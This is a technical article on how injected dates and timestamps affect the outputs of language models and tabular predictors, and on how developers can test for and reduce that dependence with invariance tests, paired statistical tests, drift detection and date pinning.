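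Thinking Machines Lab also released routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), these routines slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, and their results can still differ between types of processor.

There is no reason to expect the rounding differences caused by batching to favour right answers over wrong ones. They should therefore flip answers in both directions from one minute to the next, without making a model consistently better at night than in the afternoon.

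Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 twice a day for a week, and each day's two scores matched. If batching had flipped many answers, some of these pairs should have differed, so batching probably doesn't explain the variation between days, unless the two runs were always so close together that the load hadn't changed. They also requested a fixed version of the model, dated 13 November 2025, which makes an update less likely. But a fixed version doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's hidden instructions and server software stayed the same all week.

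### Does the date matter more than the batch?

The two main studies of injected dates appear to disagree on whether the date matters more than the batch size. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues find that accuracy varies more with the date than with the batch size (a spread of 0.78% against 0.61%), while Zahran and colleagues find that changing the date by one day has about the same effect as changing the batch size (a median churn of 4.3% against 4.2%).

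Much of the disagreement comes from the two teams comparing different dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a whole year of dates, while the 4.3% is for consecutive days. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, for which churn was 3.6% between consecutive days, 4.7% between batch sizes, and 6.3% between two plausible dates, which are usually months apart.

The measures differ as well. Since flips partly cancel, the variation in accuracy grows only with the square root of churn. The ratio between the churn for plausible dates and the churn for batch sizes therefore corresponds to

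√(6.3 / 4.7) ≈ 1.16

in accuracy. If batch sizes make accuracy vary by 0.61%, dates should make it vary by about 0.71%, which is not far from the 0.78% that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. The calculation is rough, because one team compared the probabilities of answer letters and the other had the model write out its answers.

The remaining difference could easily be chance, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried eight batch sizes, from 1 to 128, and a standard deviation estimated from eight values is uncertain by about a quarter. The true figure for batch size could well be 0.78% too.

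Zahran and colleagues made another comparison with 200 prompts that test when a model refuses. They recorded whether each model refused, answered or never finished, then repeated the run on the same date with the prompts shuffled into different batches:

| Model | Outcomes that differ between two plausible dates | Outcomes that differ after reshuffling the batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
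| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.0% | 9.0% |

The date had the larger effect in five of the six models, but a single prompt accounts for half a percentage point, and each figure in the last column comes from only one reshuffled run. For the two models that reason at length, most of the apparent date effect would probably have appeared without changing the date.

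### Cycles within the day

An injected date without a clock time changes once a day, at midnight on the server's clock, so it can make outputs differ from one day to the next. If outputs differ between Tuesday morning and Tuesday evening, and the server's midnight doesn't fall between them, the difference must have another cause. This doesn't apply to systems that also give the model the time, as OpenAI's new setting for agents does.

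Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) report variation of this kind in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, collecting 6,930 answers. The question had four statements about batteries and light bulbs, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each one it judged correctly. The average score was 0.632, with no significant drift over the three months.

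The researchers averaged each set of ten scores and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into waves of different frequencies. They also shuffled the series 1,000 times and counted a wave as significant if it was stronger than the wave of the same frequency in 95% of the shuffled copies. Six waves were significant, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together, they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages and moved the score by up to 0.139 between its highest and lowest points.

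None of the six waves has a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that there is a daily rhythm, but that it changes over the course of the week. If a weekly wave modulates a daily one, the result contains waves with frequencies of

f = 1 ± 1/7 per day

or periods of 21 and 28 hours. The 21-hour wave fits this well. The 30.9-hour wave fits less well, since it is almost two steps away from 28 hours on the frequency scale of the analysis.

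The cycles may be due to chance, because the analysis tested 87 frequencies at the 5% level, apparently without correcting for the number of tests. If there were no cycles, about four frequencies would still pass on average, and six or more would pass roughly a quarter of the time.

The size of the variation is also suspicious. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so chance alone should give averages of ten a variance of

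0.260² / 10 ≈ 0.0068

The strength of the six waves and their 20.3% share of the variance imply a total variance of 0.0069, so real changes over time could account for almost none of it. If real cycles had made up a fifth of the variance, the total should have been above 0.008.

Tschisgale and Wulff note that they used only one question and one model, and that ten answers at a time still leave a lot of random variation. They suspect server load, since a busy company might, for example, send some requests to a compressed version of the model, but they did not test this explanation. They propose comparing several companies' models with a model on a private machine, where other people's requests can't interfere. Anthropic denies in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, though this covers only its own Claude models.

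They also advise researchers to spread measurements evenly over at least a week. This would average out a daily or weekly cycle if one exists, but it would also mix results from seven injected dates.

### Updates to the model and its software

Companies sometimes replace a model with a new version under the same name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked whether a number such as 17077 is prime. In March, GPT-4 followed the instruction to reason step by step, found the number's square root and checked whether any smaller prime divides it. The benefit of this instruction changed greatly by June:

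| Gain in accuracy from step-by-step reasoning | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.4 points | −0.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.9 points | 15.8 points |

Someone who tested only GPT-4 and didn't know about the new version might have blamed the season, as some ChatGPT users did that December. While both versions are available, a developer can rule out the season by running them on the same day with the same date in the prompt.

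If only the current version is available, the developer can put the old date back and compare the new outputs with the stored ones. If the date caused the change, the two should match, apart from some differences due to batching. If they don't, something else has changed.

Upgrading software on a developer's own machine can have the same effect as a silent update. In a pilot test by Zahran and colleagues, upgrading the Transformers library from version 4.48.2 to 4.55.0 changed 10 of 32 responses, although the model, the prompt and the date stayed the same. Upgrading from an older release that can't read the clock also changes the date that Llama 3.2 receives.

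### Faults on some servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three faults that overlapped in time.

From 5 August, the company's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed requests then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

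A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A prompt that worked once could fail the next time. A fault of this kind could make quality depend on server load even if the company did not intend this.

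A fault that starts on a particular day may look like a date effect in a daily score. But a new date applies to every request, whereas these faults affected only some requests, and some platforms more than others. On Amazon's service, which also offers Claude, misdirected requests peaked at 0.18%, and the fault that produced stray characters didn't occur at all. Sending the same prompts to both services on the same day could therefore have revealed a difference that the date didn't cause.

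But such a test needs many requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test with 96 questions will average less than one affected answer. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### When the cases change

A model can also perform worse because the world has changed. Over a decade, the AUC of one hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is barely better than guessing. In that time, the patients, their treatment and the way staff keep records can all change along with the dates in the records.

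In a logistic regression, a date column can't cause a fall in AUC among patients admitted on the same day. It adds the same amount to each of their scores, so their ranking stays the same, and AUC depends only on the ranking. The date could still cause false alarms, and in a model built from decision trees it can also change the ranking.

A hospital can separate the two causes by rescoring its recent patients with dates from the training period, leaving everything else in their records unchanged. If the AUC recovers, the model's dependence on the date caused the drop. If it stays low, the hospital should look for changes in its patients, treatment or record-keeping.

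## How can timestamp dependence be found in a deployed system, and reduced?

Just as a hospital can rescore its recent patients with a different date, a developer can routinely test a system by saving a few hundred real requests, rerunning them with only the timestamp changed, and counting the outputs that differ. If the correct answers don't depend on the timestamp, any change beyond the normal variation between identical runs is a fault.

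This is an invariance test, which changes something irrelevant in the input and checks that the output stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for language software as part of a testing method called CheckList. One test swapped place names in tweets about airlines, which shouldn't affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon gave a different answer in 7.0% to 20.8% of cases.

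Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that compares the outputs for related inputs instead of checking each output against a known answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this helps when the right answer is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. A company with 500 logged customer questions rarely has a verified answer to each one, but it can still see that 30 answers changed with the date. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer on every date will pass the test.

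A model that ignores dates altogether could also pass tests in which the output should stay the same. CheckList therefore includes directional tests, in which the output should change in a known way, and a set of date tests needs both kinds. For example, if a user's birthday falls between two dates, the age in the answer should go up by one.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 such rules from earlier work and applied 36 of them to three language models in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average, but the researchers read 937 of these failures and found that only about 60% were real faults. A paraphrase, for instance, can change the meaning of a text so that a different answer may be right, whereas changing the date above an algebra problem doesn't change the correct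 answer.

But their tests wouldn't have found a date effect, because they changed only the text under analysis, not the instructions around it. Their testing tool, described in *LLMORPH* (2026), is open source and designed for others to extend, so a developer could add a rule for dates.

### Capturing what the model reads

The developer first has to save the input exactly as the model receives it. For a language model, that is the full text after the chat template has run. For a predictor trained on tables, it is the row of numbers after software has converted the time. A log of users' messages isn't enough, because software adds the date later. When a company's servers add the date, the developer can't see the full text, but can at least ask the model for today's date and record the reply.

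The next step is to list every timestamp in the saved input and decide which cases it matters for. A shop's support assistant might receive these:

| Timestamp | A request where it matters | A request where it is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Injected date | "Can I still return this?" | "How do I reset my router?" |
| Order date | "Can I still return this?" | "Which cable fits this screen?" |
| Revision date of a help page | "What was the returns policy in May?" | "Translate this page into French." |
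| Collection date of a help page | "When did you last check this page?" | "What was the returns policy in May?" |

Whether a timestamp is relevant depends on the request, so someone has to sort the cases. A language model can do most of the sorting, but a person should check a sample.

Changing one timestamp can make it contradict another. If a case includes an order from 3 March, moving the current date back to January puts the order in the future, and the output may reasonably mention the discrepancy. Cases without other dates are better for testing dates far from the present.

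### Which dates to try

A useful set combines random dates with dates on which software or models are more likely to fail:

| Dates | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring days, such as 14 and 15 July | Ordinary variation from one day to the next |
| 31 January and 1 February, 31 December and 1 January | Errors in date arithmetic, and jumps when the month or year changes |
| The days on which clocks go forward or back | Time zone errors |
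| 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000 | Behaviour after a computer loses its clock setting |
| 26 July 2024 | Behaviour when a Llama template can't read the clock |
| Dates in each future year of planned use | Extrapolation in tabular models, and behaviour trained to start in a certain year |
| Eight or more random dates from the period of use | The variation that users will typically meet |

The dates should also have the same number of tokens, as they did in the safety tests by Zahran and colleagues. Otherwise the test changes both the date and the position of everything after it.

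Developers can quickly rank dates by their effect on a model's next-token probabilities, because the model doesn't have to write full answers. But in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the six real dates that most shifted a model's output reduced accuracy no more than random dates did. A developer who wants to know how dates affect accuracy therefore has to score the answers.

The fewer cases a test includes, the more timestamp dependence it can miss. If none of n answers changes between two dates, the true share of answers that would change is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A test with 300 unchanged answers rules out a rate above about 1% at that confidence level, but it could easily miss a fault that affects one request in 1,000.

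### Moving the clock or editing the prompt

A developer can edit the date in the saved prompt or set the host computer's clock to another day. Editing the prompt changes only what the model reads, so any difference beyond noise comes from the model. Changing the clock also tests the software around the model, including the template function that reads the clock, time zone conversions, stored prompts, and search filters that favour recent pages.

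Changing the system clock may not reveal that a model is sensitive to dates. Llama 3.1's template doesn't read the clock, so a developer who changes the clock from July to December sends the same prompt twice and sees no change. Changing the local clock also doesn't affect a date that a company's servers insert. The developer should therefore check that the date in the captured prompt has changed.

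Moving the clock can also break things outside the model. Security certificates are valid only between two dates, so a machine set to 1970 will usually reject secure connections. An assistant that can't reach its search tool as a result will answer differently. If moving the clock changes the outputs but editing the date in the prompt doesn't, the cause lies outside the model.

Some faults appear only as time passes. tianpan.co's *Temporal Context Injection*, an April 2026 blog post for developers, describes a system that builds its prompt at 11:45 pm and reuses it for an hour. A request at 12:15 am still contains yesterday's date, so an agent asked to schedule something for tomorrow schedules it for today. The post recommends sending test requests just before and just after midnight.

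### Measuring the noise

Batching and other causes can change answers even when the input stays the same, so the developer also has to rerun the unchanged inputs. Alternating these reruns with the runs that use a new date ensures that server load affects both about equally.

If more answers change when the date changes than when the same prompt is rerun, the date affects the output. But the model may be no more sensitive to dates than to other small edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, which looks like bias, but rewording one sentence changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant when they compared each edit with a rewording of about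 the same length.

A fair control for a change of date would be another edit of one or two tokens in the system prompt, such as a different city for the company's office. Researchers need this control to make a claim about how models treat time. A company that only wants to know whether its answers will change overnight doesn't need it, because its office address won't change overnight.

### Nineteen to one

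When the right answers are known, the developer can also test whether a date makes the model worse. Llama-3.2-3B gave these results on the 96 MMLU questions used by Zahran and colleagues:

| | Right on 25 February 1941 | Wrong on 25 February 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 14 July 2026 | 48 | 19 |
| Wrong on 14 July 2026 | 1 | 28 |

McNemar's test uses only the 20 questions whose result changed. If neither date were better than the other, each of these questions would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences. In one of them, no question turns from wrong to right, and in 20 of them exactly one does. The probability of one or none is therefore 21/2²⁰. A result of 19 to 1 in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the test doubles this figure:

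p = 2 × 21 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If the date made no difference to accuracy, a split this uneven would occur about four times in 100,000.

Comparing each question with itself makes the test much more sensitive. A standard test that treats the two runs as separate groups of 96 questions, with 67 and 49 right answers, gives p ≈ 0.008, about 200 times larger than the paired test's p-value. The standard test does not use the fact that 76 questions had the same result on both dates.

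McNemar's test can detect a change in accuracy, but it misses flips that cancel out. In the IFEval comparison where seven of Llama-3.1-8B's answers turned wrong and seven turned right, the test gives p = 1, even though one answer in seven flipped.

To test for flips of that kind, the developer can apply the same formula to different counts. Suppose that among 200 cases, 18 answers change with the date but not in a plain rerun, and 6 change in the rerun but not with the date. The probability of a split at least this uneven among 24 cases is

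p = 2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626 + 42,504 + 134,596) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to choose 0 to 6 cases out of 24. This version doesn't require any right answers.

Researchers commonly use the exact test for such comparisons. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to two prompts that judge the same set of answers, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to pairs of code snippets.

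### Testing many dates

Testing many dates makes it likely that a harmless one will look harmful by chance. If a developer tests 20 harmless dates and treats any result with p below 0.05 as a sign of harm, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, when the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Zahran and colleagues corrected for their 24 combinations of model and benchmark, so the p-value for the 1941 result becomes 24 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.001, which is still significant. For gpt-oss on 31 December 2016, 23 IFEval answers changed from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, which gives p = 0.011 before correction and about 0.26 after.

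Holm's method is a little less strict than Bonferroni's and protects equally well against false alarms. For 20 dates, it sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0026 and 0.02, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, which uses a limit of 0.0025 for every date. Under Holm, the second is also significant, because its limit is 0.05/19, or about 0.00263. Both methods remain valid when the tests share the same questions, as they do here.

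### Comparing confidence and refusals

Counting changed answers misses a fall in confidence from 95% to 85%, because the answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the probabilities for each case detect effects far more readily than the share of answers that change. For each case, a developer can subtract the confidence on one date from the confidence on another, then report the typical and largest differences. If the system sends answers with less than 80% confidence to a person, the number of cases that cross this threshold when the date changes matters most.

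Calibration is measured over a set of answers, so it can't be calculated for a single case. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of small changes to French texts, handles this with a paired bootstrap. The method draws cases at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, keeps the original and altered versions of each case together, and recalculates the difference in calibration between the two versions. The spread of these differences over 10,000 draws shows how much the result depends on which cases were in the test. The study draws questions about the same passage as a group, which is sensible because a model's errors on them are probably related.

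An evaluation should count refusals and unfinished answers separately from wrong answers, because all three lower accuracy. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" is a quick way to find refusals, but it is easy to get wrong. Zahran and colleagues found that one such search missed every refusal by gpt-oss until they converted the model's curly apostrophes into straight ones.

### Checks for predictors trained on tables

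A developer can test a predictor trained on tables by adding one year to every date in recent records and comparing its probabilities before and after. Whoever trains the model can also find the dependence before deployment.

Time-ordered validation trains the model on earlier records and tests it on later ones, for example January to September and then October to December. A random split puts records from every month in both sets, so a rule tied to one particular week still works on the test set. Training the model with and without the time column shows whether the column is a shortcut. These AUC values are invented:

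| | Random split | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| With the time column | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Without the time column | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Here, the column appears to improve performance on the random split but worsens it on later data, so the developer should remove it. If the column also helped on the later months, as the hour of a blood test might, its information would have stayed useful for at least that long.

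Shuffling the time column shows how much an existing model relies on it, without retraining. The developer randomly swaps the column's values among the test records and measures how far the score falls. If software has split the time into separate columns for hour, weekday and month, these must move together. Otherwise the model may recover the time from the columns that stayed in place, or receive combinations that never occur.

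However, shuffling uses only times already in the test data, so it can't show how the model will behave next year. In the earlier logistic example, where the probability rose every year, only moving the dates forward would expose the problem.

### Columns that act as clocks

Deleting or shuffling the time column may achieve little if other columns reveal the time. *TEDD* (Pereira, Casal Laraña and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find such columns by training a model to predict each record's timestamp from all its other features. The fraud-prevention company Feedzai first published this method in 2020. If the features don't change over time, they contain no information about the timestamp, so the model can do no better than guess the average timestamp every time.

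The score is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̂ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the true time of record i, t̂ᵢ is the prediction and t̄ is the average time. It is 0 when the model does no better than guessing the average and 1 when every prediction is exact. The R² of 0.39 for predicting the year of a hip X-ray comes from the same kind of test on images.

TEDD uses a random forest, which also shows how much each feature contributed to the predictions, so the developer can inspect the features that contributed most. The forest should be scored on records it hasn't trained on, because a forest of deep trees can nearly memorise its training data.

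Pereira and colleagues tried the method on 590,540 card transactions from about six months. The numbers in one column, TransactionID, follow the order of the transactions and so indicate time, although they look like arbitrary labels. Even after the researchers removed this column and the time itself, the remaining features predicted transaction time with an R² of 0.44. A fraud model trained on this data without a time column could therefore still learn a good deal about when each transaction took place.

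To test the ranking, the researchers added artificial features that changed over time and checked how high TEDD placed them. TEDD nearly always put a feature first when the feature's average rose gradually, even though that feature added only 0.07 to R². In a harder test, they added a column of random numbers and another with those numbers multiplied by the time. Neither column alone reveals much about the time, but dividing the second by the first gives it exactly. TEDD consistently ranked both in the top ten, while three standard methods that examine one feature at a time treated them as noise.

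A high rank shows that a feature changes over time, but not that the fraud model relies on it or that the change is misleading. Payment amounts rise with inflation, for instance, but a fraud model still needs them. TEDD could also miss a feature that repeats every day, because such a feature reveals the hour but not the date. A developer worried about the hour could train the forest to predict that instead.

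### Watching a system in use

The same comparisons can be run daily after deployment. Errors are the most direct sign of trouble, but they can take time to confirm. A bank, for example, may not learn which payments were fraudulent until weeks later. Confidence, refusals and answer length are available immediately. Grouping them by hour, weekday and date can reveal a jump at midnight, or a predicted risk that climbs month after month while the number of real cases stays level.

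Live requests vary by hour, since people who write at 3 am may have different problems from people who write at noon. A fixed set of stored cases removes this variation. If the developer runs the set twice a day, once with the current date and once with a pinned date, the difference between the two runs shows the effect of the date, and changes in the pinned run from one day to the next point to other causes.

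Small, lasting changes are easy to miss among daily fluctuations. Pereira and colleagues list several kinds of control chart for this purpose. One is the exponentially weighted moving average, which mixes each new value with the values before it:

zₜ = 0.2 xₜ + 0.8 zₜ₋₁

where xₜ is today's average confidence and zₜ is the smoothed value. Suppose confidence on the stored cases is normally 82.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points from day to day. The smoothed value varies only a third as much, so a limit three standard deviations below normal lies at 81.6%. If confidence falls by 0.6 points and stays there, the smoothed value will on average reach the limit on the fifth day. A chart that checks each day separately would need a limit of 80.8% for the same margin, and would give an alarm on only about one day in 15.

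### Removing, pinning or blurring the date

The simplest remedy is to remove the date from systems that never need it, such as a program that checks Python code for errors. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend deleting only the date and keeping the rest of the template. This is sensible because rewording the system prompt changed accuracy about as much as the date did. In a table, deleting the timestamp works only if no other column reveals the time, and it can discard real information, such as the fact that a doctor ordered a blood test at 4 am.

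Pinning replaces the clock's date with one chosen date. The Llama templates accept this date through the date_string setting. For other models, the developer can write a new system prompt or edit the template. Reruns then give identical answers if decoding is greedy and the setup is unchanged.

But a score measured with a pinned date still depends on which date was chosen, and no date is known to be better than the others. A team that tests with 14 July and deploys with the current date has tested only one of the many dates the system will run on. Averaging over several random dates gives a more representative score. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, scores on different dates had a standard deviation of about half a point, so the average over ten random dates would have a standard deviation of about 0.5/√10, or 0.16 points. This requires ten runs instead of one.

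Pinning is also unsuitable for most assistants, because their users ask about the present. If someone asked on 7 October how many days remain until Christmas, a model pinned to 14 July would answer 164 instead of 79. One alternative, which tianpan.co suggests for long sessions, is to leave the date out and give the model a tool that returns the current time. A question about polynomials would then reach the model without a date. However, the model has to call the tool when the answer depends on the date. If it doesn't, it may default to a year near the end of its training data.

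A prompt that gives only the month and year, such as "July 2026", changes 12 times a year instead of 365, but the model can't work out which date "next Friday" means. The output may also change more at the start of a month than it ordinarily does from one day to the next, particularly in the Llama models, which respond mainly to the month. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used only one date format, so it isn't known whether a shorter format would make models less sensitive.

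Leaving out the time of day is an easier decision for most assistants. Many systems reuse their processing of an unchanged system prompt, which they can't do if the prompt includes a clock that shows seconds. According to a post on tianpan.co, this raised an unnamed team's response times from a few seconds to more than 50. The post recommends putting only the UTC date in the system prompt and adding the user's local time to the user's message if necessary. The local time matters more than the post suggests. In summer, the UTC date changes at 8 pm in New York, so an assistant that reads only that date will be a day ahead until midnight.

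Randomising the date during training might reduce the dependence itself. If each training example appears with several random dates and the same correct answer, the date doesn't help to predict the answer, so the model may learn to ignore it. The training data would also have to include questions whose answers do depend on the date, or the model might learn to ignore the date even when it matters. Neither Zahran and colleagues nor Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this.

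Among changes elsewhere in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore collection dates didn't help, and five worked examples helped only slightly on average, with large differences between models. With the examples, the gap between the best and worst dates on multiple-choice questions narrowed from 3.46 to 1.77 points for GPT-OSS-20B but widened for four of the nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it rose from 2.88 to 3.40. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

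### Recording the date

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, logging the date takes almost no effort. If a user reports that an assistant miscounted the days to a deadline, the developer can use the log to check whether the model received the wrong date or made a mistake with the right one. Saving the finished prompt is better, because it also preserves the date's format and position, which are needed to repeat the run exactly.

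Few researchers keep such records. In August 2026, Zahran and colleagues examined the code of eleven widely used tools and leaderboards for evaluating language models. None fixed the date by default or recorded the prompt's date in its results, though some recorded when the run took place. Four could save the finished prompt, in optional or restricted logs or in a temporary store. OpenCompass saves prompts before applying the template, so the saved prompts lack the date. OpenAI's simple-evals writes a fixed date of 1 April 2024 into two of its own prompts.

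The researchers also read 16 conference papers from 2025 and 2026 that had run a model whose template inserts the current date. They counted how many papers stated each setting for those runs:

| Setting | Papers that state it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Type of graphics processor | 13 |
| Temperature, or greedy decoding | 10 |
| Limit on answer length | 7 |
| Value of the random seed | 2 |
| Version of a software library | 2 |
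| Date in the prompt | 0 |

The 16 papers aren't a random sample of the field, because the researchers started from 69 papers that name Llama-3.2, SmolLM3 or gpt-oss in their title or abstract and kept only those for which they could confirm that the template had been applied. Omitting the date matters because readers often can't recover it from the published code. The code for three of the papers includes a path that sets a fixed date (17 April, 15 July or 28 August 2025), but none of the three papers mentions this or identifies which results used it.
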